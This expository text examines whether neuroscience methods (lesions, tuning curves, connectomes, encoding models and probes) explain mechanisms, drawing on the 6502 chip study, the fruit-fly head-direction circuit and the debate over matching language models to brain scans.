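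Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) reported the largest study of such patients in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. Six centres in several countries used fMRI, EEG or both to test 353 people with brain injuries. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity. The proportion may differ elsewhere, since patients who reach specialist centres are not a random sample.

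The study also tested 112 patients who did respond visibly to commands at the bedside. Only 43 of them, or 38%, passed the brain test. The others may have been asleep or exhausted, misunderstood the instructions, or had trouble holding them in mind for long enough. Some people are poor at imagining movements, and in others the signal may be too weak to detect.

A failed test is weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Suppose doctors think there is a 30% chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands, the test detects 38% of patients who can, and it never gives a false positive. If the patient fails, the probability falls only to 21% (0.3 × 0.62 ÷ (0.3 × 0.62 + 0.7)).

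## Testing the methods on systems that can be checked

Nobody knows exactly how a person adds 36 and 59, so it is hard to tell whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal it. But researchers can test those methods on a machine that engineers already understand, and they can study animals whose nervous systems are small enough to map in full.

### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

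Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975. A group of enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) connect. From this wiring, the enthusiasts built a simulation that shows the state of every transistor at every moment and runs old video games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as if they were an animal's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing.

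Engineers explain the chip as a few modules that repeatedly fetch an instruction from memory, decode it and carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores for one number each, the chip sends both numbers to its adder. The adder is a row of smaller circuits that each add one pair of binary digits and pass any carry to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead to anything like this description.

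Jonas and Kording started with the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. One type held data between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled the flow of data into and out of the registers. These differences in wiring are real, but the researchers could say what each type did because engineers had already worked it out. The chip physically has only one type of transistor, and sorting them by their connections doesn't show how a register takes part in an addition.

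Next the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No transistor on the chip is specific to one game. Each is part of a simple circuit, such as an adder. But by the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor would count as a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stopped only Donkey Kong. Presumably, only that game needed the transistor's circuit in a way that mattered before the first picture appeared.

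Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate depends on something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness. The five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting brightness, and their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

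They also averaged the activity over small areas of the chip, much as a field potential or a BOLD signal averages over neurons. The results closely resembled brain recordings, including rhythms that differed from one area to another. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's repetitive activity and are little help in understanding how information flows through it.

To trace that flow, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether past activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. The test correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But it missed the reverse influence in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

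Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and reduced the activity to six underlying patterns. They compared these patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real features of the chip, but someone who knew about both would still not know how the chip adds numbers.

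The recordings were complete and free of noise, so missing data can't explain these failures. A circuit is an adder because of how its output depends on its inputs, and none of the experiments controlled the inputs to any part of the chip. The games also used many modules at once, so neither lesions nor correlations could separate one module from another. The instruction cycle was even harder to find because the same transistors do different things depending on the current instruction, and averaging over time or over an area of the chip mixes the steps together.

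### Was the chip a fair test?

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a thought experiment from 2014, had already explored the same idea. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. The ones with no picture all have damaged video cards, but this doesn't explain how a computer works. When Jonas presented the real experiment at a workshop, some people loved it and others thought Jonas was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

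Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was misleading. One chip can run any number of programs, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware." Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they change as they learn and may respond differently to the same situation on different occasions.

Most of these differences should make a brain harder to understand with the same methods. For example, a nervous system's ability to adjust can complicate a lesion study, as it did with the zebra finches that lost Nif and sang normally two days later. Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should have been the easier case, because it has one type of part, a clear layout and no randomness.

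Sejnowski's point about software is more damaging. A chip that can run any program doesn't need transistors reserved for one game, but brain regions do specialise to some extent. We can therefore learn something about the brain by finding a region that responds to faces, even though finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" teaches us nothing about the chip. But locating the region doesn't explain how the brain processes faces.

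The games were also poor experiments because starting one involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first picture appeared. If disabling a transistor had garbled the score later on, they would have recorded no effect. They accept that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

Suppose the researchers had made the chip add 36 and 59 over and over. In binary, this sum has one carry, which is worth 64. If disabling a transistor blocked that carry, the chip would answer 31 instead of 95, but it would still add 36 and 3 correctly. An error of exactly 64, found only in sums that need that carry, would be strong evidence of what the transistor's circuit does. But nobody would look for this pattern unless they already suspected that the chip adds in binary.

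A more systematic approach might avoid this problem. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests stimulating a single transistor and watching its output, then doing the same with small groups, and working up to the adder. Together with the wiring diagram, the results might give a description that would satisfy an engineer.

It would probably work on the chip. But as Benster says, nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether the brain can be divided that way. Damage to a brain also has less predictable effects than damage to a chip. Benster describes an experiment on zebrafish larvae in which destroying an area that researchers thought was important for swimming made them swim more often.

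The chip study is good evidence that complete data and standard analyses can leave a fairly simple machine unexplained, but only weak evidence against well-designed experiments, because it didn't include any. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) recommends repeating this kind of test on artificial networks, which resemble brains more closely than the chip does and are just as easy to observe.

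### When is a mechanism understood?

A perfect copy of the chip, like a table of all two-digit sums, gives the right outputs without explaining how it gets them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) excludes such copies by requiring a description to be economical as well as faithful. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had earlier suggested the more practical test of whether someone could repair the system when it breaks.

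The engineers' account of the chip reduces thousands of transistors to a handful of modules and lets them predict what will go wrong if one of the modules fails. An account of a brain circuit can reasonably aim for the same without covering every molecule. It should briefly describe the steps, identify the cells that carry out each one, and let experimenters correctly predict what happens when they interfere with those cells.

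### What a complete wiring diagram adds

Researchers could simulate the chip from its wiring alone because every transistor behaves in the same known way. Neurons vary much more. A wiring diagram of a nervous system, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. It doesn't directly show how strong those synapses are, whether they excite or inhibit, or how easily each neuron fires.

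The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is the oldest test of what wiring can reveal. Researchers spent a decade tracing its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, and published the result nearly 40 years ago (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*).

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, examined how well this diagram predicts the way signals actually travel. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recorded which others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable response in 1,310.

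The team then simulated the same experiment using the connectome. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, however, the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. They improved when the team adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to best fit the measurements, but remained poor.

One reason is that neurons in the worm also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the team activated it. Judging by the wiring, three kinds of neuron should have stayed silent, but they responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, these responses were weaker or absent.

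Some of the mismatch may also come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave. The worms were unusual as well, because the genes that made their neurons sensitive to light also made the worms sluggish, and the team had immobilised them. But many pairs of neurons with a direct connection showed no detectable signal between them, and that disagreement doesn't depend on a simulation. The matter is still open in 2026. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a model based on the wiring to predict which groups of neurons will act together, and finds that these groups differ from those based on Randi and colleagues' measurements, although the two sets of neurons don't match exactly.

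Researchers published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that the fly's nervous system has about 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses as the worm's. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) showed how much researchers can predict from a circuit's wiring when they also know what the circuit is for.

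Researchers pieced together the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways from earlier partial maps and built an artificial network with the same connections. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The researchers assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike, which cut the number of unknown values from over a million to 734. They then trained the network to detect movement in video clips, adjusting only those values. They used no recordings from real neurons.

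The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types where the answer was known, the typical prediction was right about whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are the motion detectors, each tuned to a particular direction.

The best group of models detects motion in much the way experiments had found. In a T4 cell that responds to upward movement, light at the centre of the cell's field of view excites it quickly, and light slightly higher up inhibits it after a delay. When a bright edge moves up, it reaches the centre first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. When the edge moves down, it triggers the delayed inhibition first, so the inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and largely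 cancels it.

The network needed both the real wiring and training on the task to predict well. With the real wiring but random values for the unknowns, it still predicted most cells' preference for brightening or darkening, but predicted directions poorly. Training on the task with only a rough diagram, showing which cell types connect but not which individual cells, also gave poor predictions.

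Even the combination left some ambiguity. In some of the 50 trained versions, the cells that detect upward movement in real flies were tuned to downward movement instead, because two of the cell types that inhibit them had swapped roles. These versions did the task almost as well, with an average error of 5.316 compared with 5.297 for the versions that matched real flies. A researcher could hardly have told the two mechanisms apart from performance alone, but could have done so by recording from one of the upward-detecting cells.

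Predictions from wiring alone have also succeeded. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) concluded from the connectome that a group of cells in the fly's visual system detects the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey say that later recordings confirmed the predicted function of one of the main cell types, Dm3. They also describe eight neurons whose connections suggested they influence the fly's escape circuit. When researchers activated these neurons with light, the giant nerve fibres that trigger an escape became more excitable.

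Models based on wiring can also mislead. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tests the common argument that a circuit's wiring must matter for a task if a model with the real wiring does better than one with scrambled wiring. Liu used a model of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. The real wiring beat a scrambled version when Liu chose settings that made the real one work, but the scrambled version won when Liu allowed only settings that fit independent evidence about which cells are most active. At the activity levels that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring learned properly in only 1 of 120 settings. Since flies do learn about smells, the most likely explanation is that the model leaves something out.

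Research on mammals is much further behind. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team had recorded from about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse as it watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect than their positions would suggest. This is a useful rule about how the cortex is organised, but it doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything. Many connections also run outside the cube. Kyllmann and Keesey cite an estimate that the data for a whole mouse brain would fill about a million laptops.

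### Two methods that brains are known to use

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening for it. A sound from the left reaches the left ear a fraction of a thousandth of a second before it reaches the right, and the owl uses this difference to work out the sound's direction.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to locate a sound. Signals from the two ears travel towards each other along a row of cells, and each cell fires most when both signals arrive together. If the sound reached the left ear first, the signal from that ear starts earlier and travels further along the row before the two meet. The position of the most active cell therefore shows where the sound came from.

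Decades later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found nerve fibres with the right delays in the owl's brainstem. These fibres lead to cells that respond when signals arrive at the same time. Mammals seem to do the same job differently, so we can't assume that people use the owl's method.

The fruit fly's sense of direction is a more complete example, because researchers have its wiring as well. A fly needs to know which way it is facing, even in the dark. To keep track, it has to add every turn to its previous heading:

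new heading = old heading + turn

with the total starting again from 0° when it reaches 360°. A fly that faces 315° and turns by 90° ends up facing 45°.

The fly represents its heading with a ring of neurons called EPG cells. At any moment, the cells in one part of the ring are active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A simplified ring with eight positions, 45° apart, illustrates how the circuit adds.

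1. **Holding the number.** Active EPG cells help to keep one another active through loops of excitation. Inhibitory cells called Δ7 suppress the opposite side of the ring. The bump can therefore last without any input from the eyes, and a second one can't easily form.
2. **Preparing both answers.** The active EPG cells also excite two sets of PEN cells. One set sends signals back to the ring one position clockwise of the bump, and the other one position anticlockwise.
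3. **Adding the turn.** When the fly goes straight, both sets are equally active and the bump stays put. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump towards the next position.
4. **Repeating.** The push continues for as long as the turn does, and a faster turn produces a stronger push. After a turn of 90°, the bump has moved two positions, from 315° through 0° to 45°.
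5. **Correcting errors.** Small mistakes build up, so signals from the eyes pull the bump back into line with landmarks. Kyllmann and Keesey describe at least ten parallel pathways that bring such signals to the compass, mostly from the upper part of the fly's view, where the sky is.

This is a real method of addition, but it is very different from the one children learn in school. It uses no digits or carrying, and the total returns to zero at 360° because the cells form a ring.

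| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Theory | Models from the 1990s, which researchers built to explain direction cells in rats, showed how a ring could hold a bump and how offset connections could move it |
| Recording | In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched the bump follow a fly's heading as it walked on a ball, and saw it persist in the dark |
| Wiring | The PEN cells' connections are offset in the way the method requires, and inhibition through Δ7 cells is strongest on the opposite side of the ring |
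| Intervention | Using light to create a bump elsewhere on the ring extinguished the original, and stimulating PEN cells moved the bump in predictable ways |

Any one of these alone would have left serious doubts. The recordings showed that the bump follows the fly's heading, but the ring might have been receiving the result of a calculation done elsewhere. The interventions make this much less likely, and they also show that the fly uses the bump. When Jonathan Green and colleagues artificially rotated the bump in flies that were walking straight, the flies turned as if to bring it back. Other cells compare the heading with the direction the fly wants to go and pass the result to neurons that control steering.

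Liu tested how much the wiring matters by simulating 155 neurons of the compass with 400 different combinations of settings. With the real wiring, the circuit could hold a bump in 42% of them. The share was 10% with the connections of the PEN cells scrambled, 5% with the output of the Δ7 cells scrambled, and zero with the whole circuit rewired. The wiring therefore matters, but it isn't sufficient, since even the real wiring failed with most settings. Whether it worked depended mainly on the balance between excitation and inhibition, which the connectome doesn't show.

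Researchers can be said to understand how the fly's compass works because they can describe its method in a few lines, say which cells carry out each step and predict what will happen when they interfere with those cells. They still don't know the strength of every connection in it, or exactly how it behaves in a fly that is free to roam.

### What is missing for human thought

A human brain scan would probably miss a circuit like the fly's compass. The largest common voxels contain several times as many neurons as a fly's entire brain. If one voxel contained the whole ring, its signal would hardly change as the bump of activity moved, because roughly the same number of cells would be active for every heading.

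Better resolution would solve only part of the problem. Fly researchers can breed thousands of nearly identical animals and switch a chosen type of cell on or off, whereas electrodes in patients can't single out one type of cell. Mapping the wiring requires slicing up the brain, so in people it is limited to samples such as the cubic millimetre that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed.

The fly researchers also had a detailed theory to test, and they could compare the bump with the fly's true heading at every moment. Researchers studying how a person adds 36 and 59 have no such record of the intermediate steps. People also use different methods, so averaging their brain activity may produce a pattern that matches none of them. Animal studies help less here than with vision or navigation, because no animal is known to add two-digit numbers by carrying.

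Researchers know a little more about arithmetic in the human brain than which areas become active. Esther Kutter and colleagues reported in 2022 that some neurons in the temporal lobes of epilepsy patients respond differently depending on whether the patient has to add or subtract.

But nobody can identify the cells that hold the carried 1, or say how the brain represents 59 while it works on the 6 and the 9. Nobody knows whether the brain calculates 6 + 9 = 15 or does something more like looking it up. Psychologists can write down plausible steps for mental addition, as in the table of methods for 36 + 59, but no one has traced any of those methods through a human brain from question to answer.

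## Artificial networks as models of the brain

Researchers can't describe how a brain understands a sentence the way they can describe the fly's compass. But they have artificial networks that handle language and images well, and they can read every activation inside them. Some researchers have therefore proposed using these networks as working models of the brain. The main evidence for this proposal comes from encoding models that predict brain activity from a network's activations.

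### Building and scoring an encoding model

Researchers scan someone listening to a story, then run the same story through a language model and record its activations. The model's units form layers, each taking input from the one before, and researchers usually test one layer at a time. For each voxel, ridge regression finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the voxel's activity. The BOLD signal lags behind the words, so researchers often enter each activation four times, with delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. They then predict the response to a new story and calculate how well the prediction correlates with the scan. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, seven people heard ten stories, nine for fitting the weights and one for testing them. Researchers test vision networks the same way, with pictures instead of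 stories.

Suppose a network has only two units, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the regression predicts a voxel's activity as 2*a*₁ − *a*₂. The researcher tests this on three new sentences:

| Sentence | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog sat in the bath | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The dog chased a ball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The dog drove a lorry | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.5, though real tests use far more data. Whether 0.5 is good depends on the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a model could get given the noise in the scan.

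Researchers can estimate the ceiling by presenting the same stimuli twice. If the two sets of responses correlate at *r*, then a fraction *r* of the variation in each is repeatable and the rest is noise. Averaging the two sets halves the noise, which raises the repeatable fraction to 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*). A perfect model's correlation with the average is the square root of that:

noise ceiling = √(2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*))

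If *r* is 1/3, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71, and a model with a correlation of 0.5 reaches 71% of it. The share of variation that a model explains is the square of its correlation, so this model explains 25% of the variation, out of the 50% that the best possible model could explain. A researcher could truthfully describe the same result as 71% of the best possible correlation or 50% of the explainable variation.

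### Scores in 2021 and now

The best-known early claim comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, did best overall. It scored close to 100% of the noise ceiling on fMRI from people reading short passages and on recordings from electrodes on the brains of people reading single sentences, but 32% on fMRI from people listening to stories.

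The ceilings were low, at 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the single sentences. A model that scored 100% therefore explained roughly 10% of the variation for the passages and 3% for the sentences. The rest might be noise, but it could also include thinking that differs from one reading to the next.

Newer systems predict activity across the whole brain during films. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) fed a film's pictures, sound and dialogue to three existing networks and trained another network to predict brain scans from their activations. The system won a 2025 contest with 263 teams. After training on data that included six seasons of the sitcom Friends, its predictions for the seventh season correlated with the measured scans at an average of 0.32. For unfamiliar films the average was 0.21, ranging from 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film to 0.26 for Pulp Fiction.

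TRIBE's average correlation was 0.54 relative to the noise ceiling. The paper calls this 54% of the explainable variation, but 0.54 is a ratio of correlations and must be squared to give a share of variation, so the true figure is nearer 30%.

Its successor, TRIBE v2, can predict the average response of people whose scans it has never used. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, most of whom they kept for testing. In the best dataset, the system's predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as strongly as the typical volunteer's own scan did. This comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a single scan contains a lot of noise that a prediction doesn't. In simulations of classic experiments, the system predicted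 extra activity in the fusiform face area for pictures of faces and in the parahippocampal place area for pictures of places.

These predictions are impressive, but they depend heavily on the network that learned from brain scans. Without it, the original TRIBE's score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. The accuracy this network adds is not evidence that a language or vision network resembles the brain before being trained on brain scans.

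### The case for a shared method

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like language models, is optimised for prediction. The models they studied had learned from text alone, yet a weighted sum of their activations could predict brain activity. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such link.

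Earlier work on vision had found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to be better at predicting activity in the visual cortex. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) extended the work on language, using scans of 304 people listening to stories to argue that the brain predicts speech over several timescales at once, while language models mainly predict nearby words.

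Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show which algorithm the brain uses. "Predicting the next word" describes what a system computes, which is Marr's top level, and many different algorithms could do it.

### Prediction or useful features

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) offers another explanation. To predict the next word, a network has to learn a lot about language, including grammar, topic and which person a pronoun refers to. The brain needs much of the same information to understand language, whether or not it is predicting anything.

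In one study, researchers used each of 97 sets of features from various language systems to predict the brain activity of five people listening to podcasts. They then compared the prediction scores with three other measures.

| What the features were good at | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.85 |
| Predicting the other sets of features | 0.86 |
| Predicting features from an English-to-German translation system | 0.78 |

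A better explanation than next-word prediction is that some features are useful for almost any language task, including predicting brain activity. The reasoning that favours next-word prediction would also suggest, from the last row, that the brain understands English by translating it into German, yet none of the five people spoke fluent German.

Like reverse inference, the original inference also goes from an effect to only one of its possible causes. If the brain predicts words, then other things being equal, a network that predicts words should fit brain data better. It doesn't follow that a network that fits well does so because the brain predicts words.

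Antonello and Huth also compared layers within one small language model. The last of its 12 layers was the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth was better at predicting brain activity, and adding the last layer to the ninth explained no more of that activity. This counts against the idea that the brain represents upcoming words as the last layer does, but the brain could still predict at a more abstract level, or on a scale too fine for fMRI. Antonello and Huth accept both possibilities and claim only that encoding models don't support the prediction theory.

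Earlier studies reported that brain activity contains information about a word before the person hears it. But words in ordinary speech depend on one another. The words "better late than" usually come before "never", so a listener's brain response to them will be related to "never" even if the brain makes no prediction. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues that found such dependencies can explain the earlier results.

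### Flawed splits and simple features

The most damaging criticism of the 2021 study is about how it split the data for fitting and testing. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned individual sentences at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage among the training sentences. Brain responses recorded close together in time tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading, so a model can use this similarity to predict test responses without any knowledge of language.

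In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model whose only features are which passage, sentence or story an item came from and which items were close together. When the team split items randomly between training and testing, this model did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, its score inevitably dropped to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

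Changing the split also removed the main evidence for the prediction theory. Among networks that take a word's context into account, those better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity.

Much of what remained had a simple explanation. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) had already compared GPT2-XL with much cruder features on the passages. The table gives the average share of variation each explained in the brain's language regions, with whole passages used for testing.

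| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 1.34% | 3.14% |
| Length, position and a fixed list of numbers for each word | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| GPT2-XL | 3.15% | 3.71% |

A word's fixed list is the same wherever the word appears, so these lists can't capture how words combine. The crude model still beat GPT2-XL in the second experiment when it used them. Across all three sets of recordings, Hadidi and colleagues found that features like these accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained.

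They also showed why GPT2-XL scored about half of the noise ceiling on average before training, when its weights were random. Position and the number of words accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained network explained. Even random activations can reveal a sentence's length, because each word in this network adds a positive amount on average, making the total larger for longer sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues had taken the untrained network's score as a sign that its design might be naturally brain-like.

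These simple features may still reflect real language processing. In the electrode recordings, for instance, activity builds up as a reader works out the meaning of a sentence, so a word's position partly indicates how much of the sentence the reader has understood. Large networks may also have been at a disadvantage, because they have more weights to fit and the datasets were small.

### The defenders' reply

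In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) reviewed an earlier version of Hadidi and colleagues' paper and agreed that the random split was a mistake, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of it. Most other studies had kept whole stretches of data for testing, and many had controlled for the rate of words. The three sets of recordings were also small, and two consisted of short, rather artificial texts. Nastase noted that studies with more people or longer stories had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores.

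This is a good defence of encoding models. Hadidi and colleagues make much the same point in their final paper. They checked 28 studies that used other recordings and found that only one had a random split. But this defence doesn't address the objection from Antonello and Huth, who found the link themselves in long stories and disputed only what it means.

Other evidence suggests that the match depends on real knowledge of language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match is specific to models trained on human language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while preserving their performance on ordinary text. The models got worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning. The researchers concluded that a language model needs to match the brain to be good at language.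 But the models would also get worse if brains and networks both rely on generally useful features and the training removed those features.

The defenders' best experiment used a language model to control brain activity. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024), five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The team used GPT2-XL to build an encoding model that predicted the average response of the left hemisphere's language regions. On sentences the model hadn't been fitted to, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses, against a ceiling of 0.56.

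The researchers then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the model and picked 250 that should produce an unusually strong brain response and 250 that should produce a weak one. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the second included "We were sitting on the couch." Three new people read them. Compared with ordinary sentences, the response was 86% higher for the first group and 98% lower for the second. When four other people read the sentences in blocks that each contained only one kind, the differences were smaller, at 13% and 57%.

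This is much stronger evidence than a correlation on familiar material, because the model had to make extreme predictions about unusual sentences and new people, and the direction of those predictions was correct. In similar earlier experiments, researchers used vision networks to design pictures that changed activity in monkeys' visual systems.

But the researchers manipulated only the sentences, not the brain's workings. Anyone can activate the fusiform face area by showing a person a face, without knowing how the brain recognises faces. Part of the explanation was also simple, since the language regions responded more to sentences that were surprising or badly formed. The model also had limits. By altering sentences step by step, the team could raise the response by 57% but failed to lower it. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which the model hadn't been trained on.

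### What a high score supports

If researchers test on separate material and control for simple features, a high score is good evidence that a network's activations contain information related to whatever makes the brain region respond. The score doesn't show which parts of the activations matter, as *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out. To find out, Lepori (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, broke the activations down into interpretable features and found that the most general ones explained brain responses best. Lepori takes this as a sign of a real correspondence, and it is also what we would expect if Antonello and Huth are right.

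It is harder to establish that a network and the brain share a method, because networks that work differently can score about equally well. A transformer has direct access to many earlier words, while a recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary. With the corrected split, Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for transformers that predict the next word over recurrent networks. The brain can't be using both methods for the same job, so a good score isn't enough to show that it uses either.

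*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar view from scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither the predictability of the words nor how much a layer compresses information explained which layers predicted it best. The match between models and brains may come mostly from the meanings of words.

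Researchers can test the inference directly by replacing the person with a network, so that they know which network should fit best. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* did this with 20 vision networks and a task in which people pick the odd one out of a set of objects. The researchers used each network in turn to generate artificial answers, then used regression to fit all 20 networks to those answers. The network that had produced the answers did not always fit best, because the regression is flexible enough to make the wrong network fit better than the right one.

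To find out whether someone carries the 1 in 36 + 59, researchers would therefore need to compare networks that add in different ways, rather than rely on one network that predicts the person's scans. They would have to know how each network adds and find sums for which the networks predict different brain activity or different mistakes.

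## Artificial neural networks: the same methods and the same errors

To find out how a trained network adds 36 and 59, researchers have to study the network itself, much as they would a brain. They call this field interpretability, and many of its methods have close counterparts in neuroscience.

| Brain research | Research on artificial networks | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern decoding | Linear probe: predicting a feature of the input from activations | Whether the activity contains information about the feature |
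| Encoding model | Predicting activations from features of the input | How much of the activity those features explain |
| Tuning curve | Finding the inputs that activate a unit most | What the unit responds to |
| Lesion | Ablation: switching off a unit or a group of units | Whether the output depends on that part |
| Electrical stimulation | Steering: adding numbers to the activations | How the output changes when the activity does |

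Some methods for studying artificial neural networks were borrowed directly from brain imaging. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probes back to fMRI decoders from the early 2000s, which several groups adapted for artificial networks around 2016. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) calls linear probes "essentially equivalent" to the pattern decoding that neuroscientists already used.

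### A probe, step by step

Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained in 2024 to distinguish true statements from false ones, using the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations in one layer. In this model, that gives 4,096 numbers.
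3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Test the weights on new statements.
5. Repeat for the other layers.

The middle layers gave the best results. With some extra processing, the probe classified 94% of new statements correctly from layer 12, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe can score highly for uninteresting reasons, such as memorising its training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task that gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 1 for "dog" and 2 for "bath". Nothing about language determines these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Ivanova and colleagues recount that overly flexible probes did learn them. A probe is more informative if it does well on the real task and badly on the control.

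The probe might also detect something that only correlates with truth. "Paris" and "Japan" rarely appear together in such sentences, so the probe could be detecting unusual word pairs. Testing it on the true sentence "Paris is not in Japan" would help rule this out.

Keller and Eisenmann conclude from the probe that the model has determined by its middle layers whether a statement is true, and that something in the later layers may be responsible when it still gives a false answer. They may well be right, but the probe shows only that the middle layers contain information about whether the statement is true. To find out whether later layers use that information, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe relies on and see whether the model's answers change.

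### Information the network does not need

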